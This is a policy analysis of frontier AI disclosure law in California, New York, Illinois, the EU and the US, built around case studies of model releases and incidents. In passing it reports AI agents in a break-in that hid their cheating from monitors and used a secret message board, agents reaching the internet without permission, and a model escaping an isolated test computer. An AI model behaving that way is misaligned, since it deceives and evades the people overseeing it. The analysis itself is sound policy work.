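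- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own. Because of the words about human oversight, a literal reading may not cover an attack that a model builds and a person decides to launch, even though the damage is the same.

### What a company must publish, and what it may report in private

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This rule would not have helped critics of the change Anthropic made to its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, because the company could have waited until 22 days after the launch to explain the change.

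The main public duty is to publish a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card with this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, its own cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

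The legislature did not list the tests a developer must run, so a developer with a thin framework may be able to publish a thin report and still comply.

Before release, the law relies on private reports. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so it does not have to include a surprising result that nobody has written up as a catastrophic risk.

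Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

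The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how open to interpretation these definitions are. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage, so only the category for deception could apply. OpenAI's agents had used a secret message board and looked for ways to hide their cheating, which seems to fit. But OpenAI was testing them at the time, and it could have argued that the episode did not show a higher catastrophic risk. The deadline for a report is also uncertain because it depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. A report was due by August 4 if that was July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, but in June if it was late May, when one team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Any report would have been confidential.

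Legislators chose much of this leniency. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and called its approach "very light-touch". Before passing the bill, legislators made the assessments of internal use confidential, limited some categories of incident to those involving actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

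### Who enforces it

Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough".

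SB 53 protects whistleblowers, whom Ball had wanted to rely on in 2024, but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and Dean Ball among its advisers, gives a more favorable account. Singer and colleagues describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. They also see the law as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. The trust is clearly in the statute, but the checking is much less developed, and Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its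 capacity for evaluation. In November 2026, they wrote that the state still had basic choices to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

There is little public evidence yet of how well enforcement works. The Midas Project filed a complaint in September 2026 about risk assessments missing from OpenAI's Astra releases, but it can lead to a penalty only if the attorney general takes it to court. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start its yearly incident reports until January 1, 2027, and their figures will be anonymized.

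### Does access for selected partners count as deployment?

Whether Anthropic had to publish anything about Mythos Preview in April 2026 depends on whether it had deployed the model under SB 53. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

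The legislature set no minimum number of users and did not require that the model be on public sale, so one outside company using the model is enough. The exception clearly covers the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview to find out what it could do. It fits most members of Project Glasswing much less well, because they ran the model on their own software to find and repair flaws. A bank that scans its payment system with Mythos Preview, for example, is evaluating the payment system rather than the model. The members' terms also limited them to security work, and Anthropic had already set the price they would pay once their free use ran out.

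Anthropic's best counterargument is that its work with early customers in the weeks before the announcement was testing. A spokesperson described it that way in March, and customers who report back on a model do help to evaluate it. Such mixed cases depend on the word "primary", and the statute contains no further guidance on how to apply it.

The date matters because the report is due no later than deployment. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7, when Anthropic published the system card. The card was on time if they were evaluating the model until then, but several weeks late if they were already using it for their own purposes. The second reading is at least as natural, though outsiders do not know what each partner did in March or what it had agreed with Anthropic.

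### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment rewriting it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text copies much of California's SB 53, including the computing threshold, the transparency report and the definition of deployment (New York State Senate, 2026). Partner access would therefore raise the same question in New York as in California.

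Some of the differences favor the regulator. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to gain time by investigating slowly. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the reports on internal use, whereas in California the company picks its own.

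The most important difference may be that the New York office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably require notice of a newly discovered capability without new legislation, though a company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the law.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company must release a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports. This is a narrower job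 than testing the models, but the auditor could notice that a company had assessed a serious risk and left it out.

Illinois's audits and its duty to have a framework begin on January 1, 2028, while registration with the state and whistleblower protections begin a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois has the same penalties as New York and a similar 72-hour deadline. Its definition of deployment also exempts access mainly for "researching" a model. This exemption might cover a few more partners, but the research still has to be about the model, so a company looking for flaws in its own software would not obviously qualify.

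Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine argues, or a patchwork, as Levi and colleagues argue. But the laws are nearly identical on when a company must tell the public about a capability, and none sets a deadline that starts when the company discovers it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of the four laws that requires a developer to notify a regulator about a particular model before release. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. California's threshold is ten times higher. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

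The notice required by the EU AI Act is mostly about a model's size. The developer has to show that the model meets the size threshold, which does not require reporting that the model can build a working cyberattack. The Act also covers only models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks, including their evaluations and their reasons for releasing the model, by the time it reaches the market. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company supplies an interim report. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

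The Code comes closer than any American law to requiring forecasts like OpenAI's. Each signatory states in its framework when it expects to develop a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The signatory sends the framework to the AI Office but does not have to announce this estimate.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code gives them 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The scope of this duty is somewhat unclear because the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that wording would risk defeating the duty's purpose, and that the Code supports a broader reading. The argument is reasonable, but a company facing a fine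 would have an incentive to argue for the narrower reading.

On August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a far greater threat than California's $1 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

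### The federal gap

The United States has no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers. A September 2026 Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no broad duty to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm.

More general federal and state laws apply once something has gone wrong. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for example by hiding a known weakness. A company that finds an alarming capability in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there has been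 no breach, no injured customer and no effect on investors.

The gap concerned lawmakers after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has also reported that some Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to make companies report attempts to evade human oversight, and senators were considering a duty to take reasonable precautions, but neither was law in mid-September.

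The federal government can influence developers in other ways. It asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, used its export control powers to order the suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reached an agreement with the companies. These measures can give officials information or delay a release, but unlike a disclosure statute, they don't give the public a legal right to information.

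### The five cases compared

In the table, "today's rules" means SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, with its Code, as they stood in early December 2026. Unless noted, the table assumes that each model used enough computing power to fall under these rules and that its developer offered it in Europe.

| Case | Would today's rules compel disclosure? | Of what, to whom and when? | Did any of these rules apply at the time? |
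|---|---|---|---|
| o3 results, December 2024 | Not of the results | Notice of the model's size to the European Commission before release. Risk results to the public once customers could use a version of o3 | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Summaries of the biological assessments and safeguards to the public by launch day. A fuller report to the EU's AI Office | No. The EU's duties began 72 days later |
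| OpenAI's first High designation in biology, June and July 2025 | The designation, yes. The forecast, not to the public | Summary of the assessment to the public by July 17, when ChatGPT agent launched. An estimate of future capabilities to the AI Office | No. The EU's duties began 16 days after the launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably | Summaries of risk assessments to the public when partners began using the model. Any assessment of internal use to California, in confidence | Yes, SB 53. The EU's rules depend on when European partners got access |
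| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | Probably not | At most a confidential summary to California, if a company had assessed the findings as a catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, but they probably did not reach the findings |

SB 53 would have changed little for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, because Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card at launch with more in it than the law requires. The law would have removed their choice not to publish, but OpenAI could still have omitted its June forecast about biology.

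### o3

In December 2024, outsiders had access to o3 only to test it. The ARC Prize Foundation had run the model on its puzzles, and OpenAI had invited safety researchers to apply to evaluate it. Both uses fall within the exception in SB 53, so OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report. It might have had to send California a confidential summary if it had assessed the risks of using o3 internally, but its safety testing was only starting.

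The first public deadline would have been February 2, 2025, before o3's release in April. OpenAI launched deep research that day, using an early version of o3. The subscribers who could use it were third parties, and SB 53 has no exception for expensive plans or limited launches, so OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments at launch. It published the system card 23 days later.

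This is an improvement, and it applies to other late reports from 2025. Google could not have postponed its summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview, and xAI would have had to publish one for Grok 4 at launch. OpenAI did not report on GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, but that would have depended on the computing power used to train it rather than on how it compared with other models. All of this assumes that the models pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is uncertain for several of them, including o3.

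None of these reports would have had to mention ARC-AGI or FrontierMath, because a score on puzzles or mathematics is not an assessment of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, or about the company's own framework. A company that advertises a record from a more powerful version than the one it will sell does not break that rule. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices might apply if the advertising were bad enough, but the case would be weak if the company's chart also showed the lower score.

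### Mythos Preview

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026. This did not count as deployment under the law because employees are not third parties. The law did require Anthropic to publish its method for managing the risks of internal use and to send California a summary of any assessment of those risks. On the default three-month schedule, Anthropic could have sent a summary of an assessment made that day as late as May 24, almost seven weeks after it announced the model publicly.

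Anthropic probably had to publish a transparency report once partners were using the model, but it is less clear how much the report had to include about hacking, the reason for the announcement. Anthropic was mainly worried that people would use the model to build attacks, but the statute's definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The model could also work alone for hours and take over a simulated network, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised including those results. A less cautious company might have reported on biological weapons and loss of control and kept its account of cyberattacks short. The Code of Practice is clearer because it lists offensive hacking among the risks that signatories must always assess, whether or not a person directs the attack.

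It is hard to say when the EU's rules began to apply to Mythos Preview. Giving a model away in the course of business can count as placing it on the market, so letting a European partner use it for free might have triggered the rules. The first partners Anthropic named were mostly American, but by June the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access.

Anthropic went well beyond these duties by publishing the costs of its searches and unflattering accounts of how early versions had behaved. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, highlights the system card's warning that the world is heading quickly toward superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. No law requires a company to publish an opinion like that. SB 53 required Anthropic to state any general restrictions on use, such as the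 limit to cybersecurity work, but not to explain why it kept the model from everyone else.

SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a transparency report on Mythos Preview only because the company decided to share the model. If Anthropic had kept it entirely to itself, the law would not have required a report, even if the model had found the same thousands of flaws. Anthropic's public framework would still have had to describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, but not what this model could do.

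### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. If no outsider was using those models, the companies had not deployed them and did not have to publish a transparency report. The findings do not fit the definition of a critical safety incident either, because there was no known injury, model theft or deception by a model. Researchers were in charge of the work, so it was not an unsupervised cyberattack. A company might still have assessed what would happen if someone stole the model or misused it internally, and California would then have received a confidential summary.

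Both companies told the federal government, though no general federal statute appears to have required it. Their accord with the White House may have included a promise to do so. European rules would at most have required notice that the models existed, if the companies planned to sell them there. The state laws due to start in 2027 would not require such announcements either, unless New York used its power to add requirements.

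SB 53 does restrict what the companies could say once they chose to speak. Their joint statement of December 5 said there was no immediate threat to the public. The law's ban on materially misleading statements covers that assurance only if the weaknesses amount to a catastrophic risk as California defines it, and it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general would need to know which algorithms are affected to determine whether the ban applies, but the companies and the government have kept that secret.

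## Do the cases show that disclosure should be mandatory?

The cases support a legal duty to publish safety results when a company releases a model, because several companies published theirs late or not at all. They give weaker support to the duty Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, which would require companies to announce a capability before release. Some people want to leave disclosure to the companies. Those who want to require it disagree about when a company should report and whether it should tell the public or only the government.

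### The case for leaving it to the companies

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser to him, is a prominent opponent of new rules. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Sacks would rely on product liability rather than government approval to keep AI companies careful, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's later plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends rules to its own advantage.

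Some Washington think tanks share parts of this view. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts a coalition that wants to limit the pace of AI with one that wants to speed up its adoption and strengthen American leadership. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. He calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

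Most of these objections concern slowdowns, approvals and conflicting state laws. A duty to publish test results is much milder, and someone who opposes licensing could accept it, as Dean Ball did in 2024.

The best evidence for keeping disclosure voluntary is that companies have often told the public more than any law requires. OpenAI warned about Astra by name 27 days before releasing it. Anthropic published the cost of its searches for software flaws and described how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from an isolated computer.

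In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive explains why a company might adopt such practices without a law. He says that good practices attract recruits, and that he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's influence. The account is still plausible, because the leading labs compete for the same small group of people. But recruits cannot respond to a finding that a company keeps secret.

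Opponents of mandates also worry that a law would freeze methods that need to change. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), which proposed a light transparency law, warns that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Events since then support the warning. If a legislature had written ARC-AGI or FrontierMath into law that summer, companies would now be filing near-perfect, uninformative scores. If it had adopted Anthropic's numbered safety levels, the law would still rely on levels that the company itself no longer uses as a guide. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a poor reason to let a company withhold information about the tests it chose to run, which is all that California's SB 53 requires it to publish.

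Regulatory capture is a weak objection to mandatory disclosure. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a costly rule can protect them from new competitors. But SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of those already write system cards. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would also have exempted smaller developers, with suggested limits of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

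Liability has a different weakness: nobody can sue until a product has hurt someone and the injured person has found out what caused it. The public would not have learned about the biological tests on Claude Opus 4 or the weaknesses in cryptography through a lawsuit, because neither had injured anyone. Liability may also discourage a company from writing down an alarming result that a plaintiff could later use. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that the threat of lawsuits cannot ensure safety by itself.

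The voluntary approach fails most clearly when a company declines to take part. xAI sold Grok 4 for up to six weeks without a model card. Its competitors were publishing cards, and a researcher at one of them called the omission reckless, but neither their example nor the criticism led xAI to publish sooner.

### Does disclosure last only while it is cheap?

In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic also argued that writing the existing practice into law would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Competition could lead companies to withdraw them. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom.

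One argument for mandatory disclosure is that competition discourages companies from disclosing voluntarily. Disclosure takes staff time, gives hints to competitors and may frighten customers, and a rival that stays silent avoids all of these burdens. A company that is far ahead can accept the disadvantage. When several companies are close, even one that would like to be open has a reason to disclose less, and it may prefer a law that puts the same burden on everyone.

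If this is right, disclosure should shrink as competition grows, and the record from 2025 fits that. Google and xAI published safety reports weeks late, OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Opus 4. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell, though partly because the researchers changed how they calculated it.

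The record from 2026 fits less well with the idea that competition discourages disclosure. Competition became fiercer, yet Google and SpaceXAI published fuller reports than before, and Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and an analysis of newly identified internal risks within 30 days. Companies may have become more willing to disclose, or they may have been responding to the law, because the EU's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Either explanation would account for the improvement, so the 2026 record doesn't settle whether disclosure should be mandatory.

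The cost of an unwelcome finding has risen. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. At that valuation, an alarming paragraph in a system card could cost shareholders billions of dollars within hours. Securities law may force a company to disclose some findings that matter to investors, but its lawyers will also review each draft more cautiously than before.

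Publishing longer reports does not solve the problem. Dario Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as a national standard, concludes that publishing is not enough. Under SB 53, it argues, a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. If a company finds that a model already on sale poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law does not require it to reduce that risk. The group cites a report commissioned by Governor Newsom, which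 used the tobacco industry as its example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and organizations including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders. They welcomed the labs' recent voluntary commitments but objected that the commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally.

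Two of the cases support the demand for outside checking. xAI published a rate of lying above the limit in its own framework and sold the model anyway. Although the rate was public, no one had the authority to act on it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had mainly been trying to hide their cheating, which many news reports had missed.

Disclosure alone would also have done little in the case of the break-in, because OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the early warning signs and a company can't report a danger it hasn't recognized. An auditor might have noticed sooner, though METR and Redwood Research arrived afterwards, when they already knew what to look for.

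### The incentive not to look

A company that must report its test results can comply and still disclose less by running fewer tests. This is a serious objection to any mandate, and it applies to SB 53, which covers only the assessments a company has made.

If a law requires companies to disclose test results but not to run the tests, a company that tests less thoroughly has less to report and looks safer. The biological tests of 2025 show how this incentive would work. Anthropic ran a trial of Opus 4 with human participants and then had a worrying figure to publish. OpenAI listed no such trial for ChatGPT agent, so it had no such figure to explain. Both companies disclosed voluntarily, and there is no evidence that OpenAI avoided a trial in order to have less to report.

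Requiring the tests as well would help only if the tests are good, because a tester who makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities will get a reassuring score. A legislature can require a company to test for help with biological weapons, but it can hardly specify in a statute how much effort the testers should make. Someone outside the company has to judge that, so a testing requirement still depends on independent evaluators and on who chooses and pays them.

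Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly base their reporting duties on frameworks that the companies wrote. A company can avoid having to announce that a model has crossed a threshold by setting the threshold high, describing it vaguely or removing it. OpenAI has removed one category, persuasion, and described its "High" threshold for cybersecurity inconsistently. Neither was necessarily an attempt to avoid disclosure, but under a mandate each could have had that effect.

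Regulators could write the thresholds themselves, but they would face the objection that rules can freeze thresholds too early, since nobody in 2024 had a good measure of an AI model's ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. The EU's Code of Practice is a reasonable compromise because it lists the kinds of risk that every company must assess but leaves the choice of tests and tiers largely to the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and let federal agencies set minimum standards based on the industry's better practices, which the agencies could change without a new law.

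### Should the deadline be the release date?

Some supporters of a mandate think lawmakers require disclosure at the wrong time. SB 53 and New York's law both require a public report at deployment, which is convenient because companies already test models and write system cards then. One AI safety researcher argued in an online essay that this timing has significant drawbacks.

Companies rush to release models, and the process is already complicated. If a document can delay a launch, employees will be under enormous pressure to finish it on time, even if quality suffers, and safety researchers will spend their time badly. One researcher thinks most of the danger probably comes from models inside the company, which could be stolen or act against their developer's wishes. A company has usually been running a model for a while before releasing it. Tying every duty to release may also teach people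 that a model is harmless until then, and it gives companies no natural occasion to report on a model they never sell.

The researcher would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within about a month of each release. An extra rule could cover any model that a company has kept internal for longer than a set period and that is more than trivially ahead of its released models. Companies could delay publication by a few months to protect their plans. The researcher did not want the duty to begin at internal deployment, because that would make the rush worse and companies would fight it.

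There is good evidence that companies have rushed their disclosures. Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. OpenAI published three successive versions of one figure in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours. The evidence on internal models is stronger. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

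Quarterly reports would not always come sooner, however. Suppose that companies had to publish on the last day of each calendar quarter.

| Model | Next quarterly deadline | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | June 30, 2025 | 39 days after Anthropic published its results at launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 31, 2026 | 7 days before the announcement, but 5 days after the leak |
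| GPT-6 Astra | September 30, 2026 | 54 days after OpenAI's first warning, 27 days after release |

If the developers of Opus 4 and Astra had met only the quarterly deadline, they would have told the public later than they did. The researcher accepts that reports will sometimes come after a model is in use. Readers would then use the results for an earlier model as evidence about the next one. This works if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin.

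Progress in early 2026 was so abrupt that a reader who relied on an older model's results would have badly underestimated the newer one. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that it gave its staff Mythos Preview, which was far better at building working attacks. The researcher foresaw this problem and wrote that reports would have to be more frequent if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

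A law could require a short summary of the main results at release and a fuller quarterly report that includes models still inside the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are the nearest existing practice. If the duty began only at release, a company could avoid reporting on a powerful model by keeping it to itself. Quarterly reports would weaken that incentive.

### Telling the government first

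The strongest reason to avoid public disclosure is that some findings are dangerous to publish. In June 2024, four months before Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) set out a system for handling such findings privately. "Dual-use" capabilities are those that people could use for either attack or defense.

In this system, a finder, who may be the developer or an independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, mainly agencies responsible for particular kinds of risk. The defenders investigate and respond before the capability becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues based the system loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. They wanted Congress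 to create the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements, so confidential reporting in their scheme is partly compulsory.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Brass and others) focuses on how to get companies to report honestly. In a voluntary version of the scheme, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. Some reports would leave out the company's name. In a compulsory version, the law would protect companies from liability arising from what they reported, and punish them for negligent or deliberate misreporting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the narrower recommendation that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from capabilities they developed through AI-accelerated research.

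The record gives this approach considerable support, because early private notice to people who could fix something did measurable good. In one scenario from the 2024 proposal, a developer discovers before deployment that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the developer and the government then use the model to defend critical infrastructure. Less than two years later, Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, though it relied mainly on companies and nonprofits rather than a government coordinator. Its partners fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and OpenBSD's developers fixed a flaw in their system before the public had heard of the model. There is little evidence that anyone used the public warnings of 2025 to prepare.

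The cryptography findings show the limits of private notice. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first, as these proposals recommend, and publishing an attack would have been reckless. But outsiders still can't tell whether the companies reported quickly or how long officials waited before warning anyone. The NSA and its partner agencies then issued two texts that seemed to contradict each other, and rumors spread in the absence of a clear account. Private notice also creates the imbalance of knowledge that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to prevent.

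A confidential system also depends on the government being able to use the reports. O'Brien and colleagues identified problems with the reporting system under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Experts they interviewed repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. When definitions are vague, companies that fear penalties may report everything and overwhelm officials, as has happened with the US hotline for child sexual abuse material. Companies that doubt the law's protections may report too little.

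Companies may also fear what the government will do with a report. Whatever led the US government to order the suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a company that remembers the order will hesitate to tell officials about its next model. The protection from lawsuits that Kolt and Brass suggest would not help, because the order was not a lawsuit. A public record of when each report arrived would protect both sides a little, since officials could not quietly ignore a report and the company could prove it had made one.

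Confidential and public reporting can work together. O'Brien and colleagues describe their system as a minimum for sharing information rather than a maximum. A company could tell the government about a finding immediately, tell the public within weeks that it exists and what kind of system it affects, and withhold the method until most people are safe.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The draft grew out of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework under which developers would publish summaries of their tests, system cards and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

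*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

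AI safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or government standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

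The complaint about evaluators matters most for disclosure. The 72-hour report is the part of the draft most likely to reveal a dangerous capability before release, but an evaluator hired for being undemanding is unlikely to find anything to report.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its author wants. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

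The episode complicates the charge of regulatory capture, which Sacks made against Amodei's proposals for more regulation. Other critics accused Anthropic of seeking too little regulation and of protecting itself from the government. In November, a group that included Dan Hendrycks, the safety adviser to xAI, signed a statement accusing the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Both sides have reason to distrust any rule, strict or lenient, written by a company it will govern.

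### Amodei's outline of November

Amodei published his own outline on November 30, six weeks after the leak. It differs from the draft on some of the points that had angered critics. Government agencies, or outside organizations licensed by the government, would test frontier models. A federal law would mainly set minimum standards, and states could go further in most areas. The government could use a defined administrative process to block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

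The outline's duties would begin much earlier than SB 53's. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. They would also have to "publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to that model". Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether the company's safety practices worked as described.

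Under these rules, licensed testers and embedded evaluators would probably have learned what Mythos Preview could do while only Anthropic's staff were using it. The public might have heard that an early version had escaped from its test computer, if that counted as a serious incident. But the public might not have heard about the model's skill at building attacks, because an ability that has caused no trouble is not an incident. The cryptography findings might also have gone unreported, because researchers made them on purpose.

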